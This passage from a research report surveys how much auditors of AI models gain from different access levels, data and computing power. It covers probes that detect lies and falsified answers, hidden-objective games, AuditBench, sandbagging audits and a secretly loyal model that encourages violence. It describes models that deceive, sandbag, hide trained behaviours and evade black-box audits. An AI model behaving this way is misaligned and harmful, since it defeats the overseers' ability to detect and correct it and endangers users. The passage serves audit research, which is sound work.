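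*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer runs the model on a whole sample and the auditor checks the claimed results on a small part of it. The sample still grows with 1/g², where g is the gap the audit has to resolve, but the number of evaluations the auditor runs grows only with 1/g. If the gap were one tenth as large, the sample would be 100 times larger, but the auditor would run only ten times as many evaluations.

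These calculations apply only to inputs like the ones the auditor tried, so they offer no assurance about a backdoor such as the one suspected in the stadium software.

### Varying access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much different resources help with three audit tasks. As the auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do each task and then tested on new cases. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how much data it had, and how large it was, using size as a stand-in for computing power. They ran every combination of these settings 64 times.

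The first level of access was to the model's output. The next added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output. Further levels added hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer closest to the output.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
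| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers give yes-or-no answers, as a loan model might. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often a classifier answers yes. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe's estimates by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps. For example, if a probe estimates gaps of 0.12 and 0.25 when the true gaps are 0.10 and 0.30, its errors are 0.02 and 0.05, and the mean absolute error is 0.035.

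For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut this error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

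### Falsified answers

The second task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to the wrong input. For example, an auditor might query a lender's model about an applicant whom the model rejects, and the developer might instead report the model's output for a similar applicant whom it accepts. In the experiment, the researchers chose substitutes that resembled the original input and had scores about as far from the decision threshold, so that an unusual level of confidence would not reveal the substitution.

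They scored this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With outputs alone, the probes did no better than chance, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A bare yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it. On average, the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries made little difference beyond about 100 per model.

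Cheating was much easier to detect when the researchers picked the closest input that had the opposite answer and ignored the model's confidence. Most of these substitutes were borderline cases, so the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how careful the developer has been, which the auditor can't know in advance.

### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from a public dataset called Liars' Bench. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. For example, when told to deceive, Llama denied that Bishkek was a city and described it as a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

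A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, averaged over the four models. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers reached 0.90, and one with both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98. Further hidden layers added at most 0.01 each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The average hides large differences between models. These are the results for the largest probes, where access without hidden layers includes word probabilities.

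| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Access to a single hidden layer helped far more than thousands of extra transcripts for Qwen. The extra transcripts helped more for Mistral, and the two helped about equally for Gemma. A developer could therefore offer more data in place of access to a hidden layer without weakening the audit for some models, but not for others.

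The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of these lies, the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, or chose a wrong option, after the user stated a harmful purpose. In others, the model claimed a personality trait opposite to the one it normally reports. On the wrong-option lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

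More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores on unfamiliar lies. On the wrong-option lies, the Llama and Mistral probes scored best with word probabilities and worse when they also used hidden layers. More transcripts of the original kind also slightly lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies for probes with hidden-layer access. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have overfitted to features peculiar to models told to deceive. An auditor in this position should probably ask for examples of other kinds of lie before more examples of the same kind.

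### Deciding which limit to raise

These results support the argument that one kind of access can replace another, but only for some questions. To show need, an auditor should therefore explain why the particular resource would help. The medical chatbot's auditor had good reason to ask for more queries, since access to activations would probably have added little to a comparison of error rates. If the auditor had suspected that the developer was swapping answers, a higher query cap would not have helped while the auditor could see only the outputs. For detecting lies, a developer might reasonably share only the hidden layer nearest the output.

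An auditor can't draw these curves during an audit, because that requires every level of access and a set of cases with known answers. Researchers or a public body would have to draw them beforehand using similar models. A mediator could then consult the results when a developer proposed a substitute.

The existing curves are a weak basis for a real decision. The first two tasks used classifiers with only five input features, trained on synthetic data. The third used open-weight language models, which are considerably less capable than the leading closed ones, and tested them in short, single-question conversations. Other audit methods might also do better with the same resources.

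The probes also had help that an auditor would often lack. With 50 queries per group, the formula above gives a worst-case margin of about 20 points, but the fairness probes had learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew. In the third task, "data" means transcripts already labelled as honest or deceptive. An auditor can create some by instructing a model to lie about simple facts, but the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest these transcripts are not enough.

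### The search for a hidden objective

In a 2025 test of auditors, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, by exploiting flaws in its scoring.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team worked without it, and the game can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

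Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors, so the researchers could run it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck with an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and for searching its training data by meaning were key to winning. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

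### When better questions worked best

*AuditBench* found much less benefit from looking inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with various tools, then submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

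The best tools were black-box. One had the model continue raw text, another had it write the user's side of a conversation, and a third had it complete an answer whose opening words the auditor supplied. These tools were no better than chat when the agent used them directly, but success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them.

One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. But when the agent had the model write user messages, using prompts from a second AI, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

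White-box tools had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Some tools misled the agent. For instance, when the agent adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it did not have.

The *AuditBench* result doesn't directly contradict the 2025 game, because the *AuditBench* agent could not search the training data. Stronger agents may also make better use of white-box tools. The study also shows that "black-box access" is as loose a term as "grey-box access", because its black-box tools let the agent write the opening of the model's answer and generate the user's messages, which ordinary chat interfaces don't allow.

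In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason for the mixed results. They trained 720 small models to make decisions by a hidden rule. One model, for example, might break a safety policy when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was high. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned a false one. For each model, an AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

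When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, the best white-box tools, which used gradients, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box auditors of models with planted biases in clinical reasoning did better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

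Suppose a model says it rejected a job applicant for lack of experience, but still rejects the applicant after the auditor adds ten years of experience to the CV. The explanation is then probably false or incomplete, and more questions of that kind may not reveal the real reason. An auditor could use this result to support a request for white-box access.

### Widening access in two stages

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that came close to testing staged access directly. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Another team had to identify which ones.

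In the first stage, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. Activation probes detected one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms, partly because the opposing team had trained harmless quirks into the models, such as overusing double negatives.

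In the second stage, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test was enough to restore the hidden ability, and the auditors found the model they had missed. But this training sometimes improved the normal models too, so a better score did not prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

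Wider access helped, but an auditor who had been sure of the first-stage results might never have asked for the second stage. In the earlier example, evaluators see signs of sandbagging on their eighth day and want to examine the model's activations. This result suggests that fine-tuning might be the better request, and it requires a lower level of access under the scheme proposed by Charnock and colleagues. The experiment had one team of auditors and five models, which is too few to give reliable success rates. The opposing team had also trained its models to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer might, and accidental sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect.

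### Not knowing what to look for

More queries may not help an auditor who doesn't know what the fault looks like. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly serve a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of such conversations and behaved normally almost everywhere else.

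Auditors using five standard black-box techniques found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user triggered it. When they learned the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most techniques did much worse.

Each of these zeros comes from 30 responses, so by the 3/n rule it excludes only rates above about 10%. The actual bound is weaker, because the responses came from ten prompts tried three times each and so were not fully independent. A larger sample of the same prompts would probably not have revealed the behaviour, because it was common in a kind of conversation that the auditors were not having. Testing 50 politicians with 20 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

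The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from the data and had an AI model rate how worrying each one was. When one in eight training conversations promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating promoted it. When about one in 32 did, one of the three highest-rated conversations promoted it. The auditor could find these conversations without knowing the politician's name.

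A limit of 100 records could therefore be enough if the harmful examples were common. If one record in 32 is harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. At one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 10%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 records to raise it to 95%. An attacker could also disguise the examples so that neither a person nor an AI model reading them would notice anything wrong.

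### Planted faults and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments used faults that researchers had planted, because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted the same behaviours with seven training methods and found that an interpretability tool's success varied greatly with the method, even when the behaviour was equally strong. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained with the method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for those trained with the hardest.

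*Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. If an auditor cites an experiment to justify deeper access, the developer can fairly ask how the researchers planted the fault. The same question applies when a developer cites *AuditBench* to argue that black-box access is enough.
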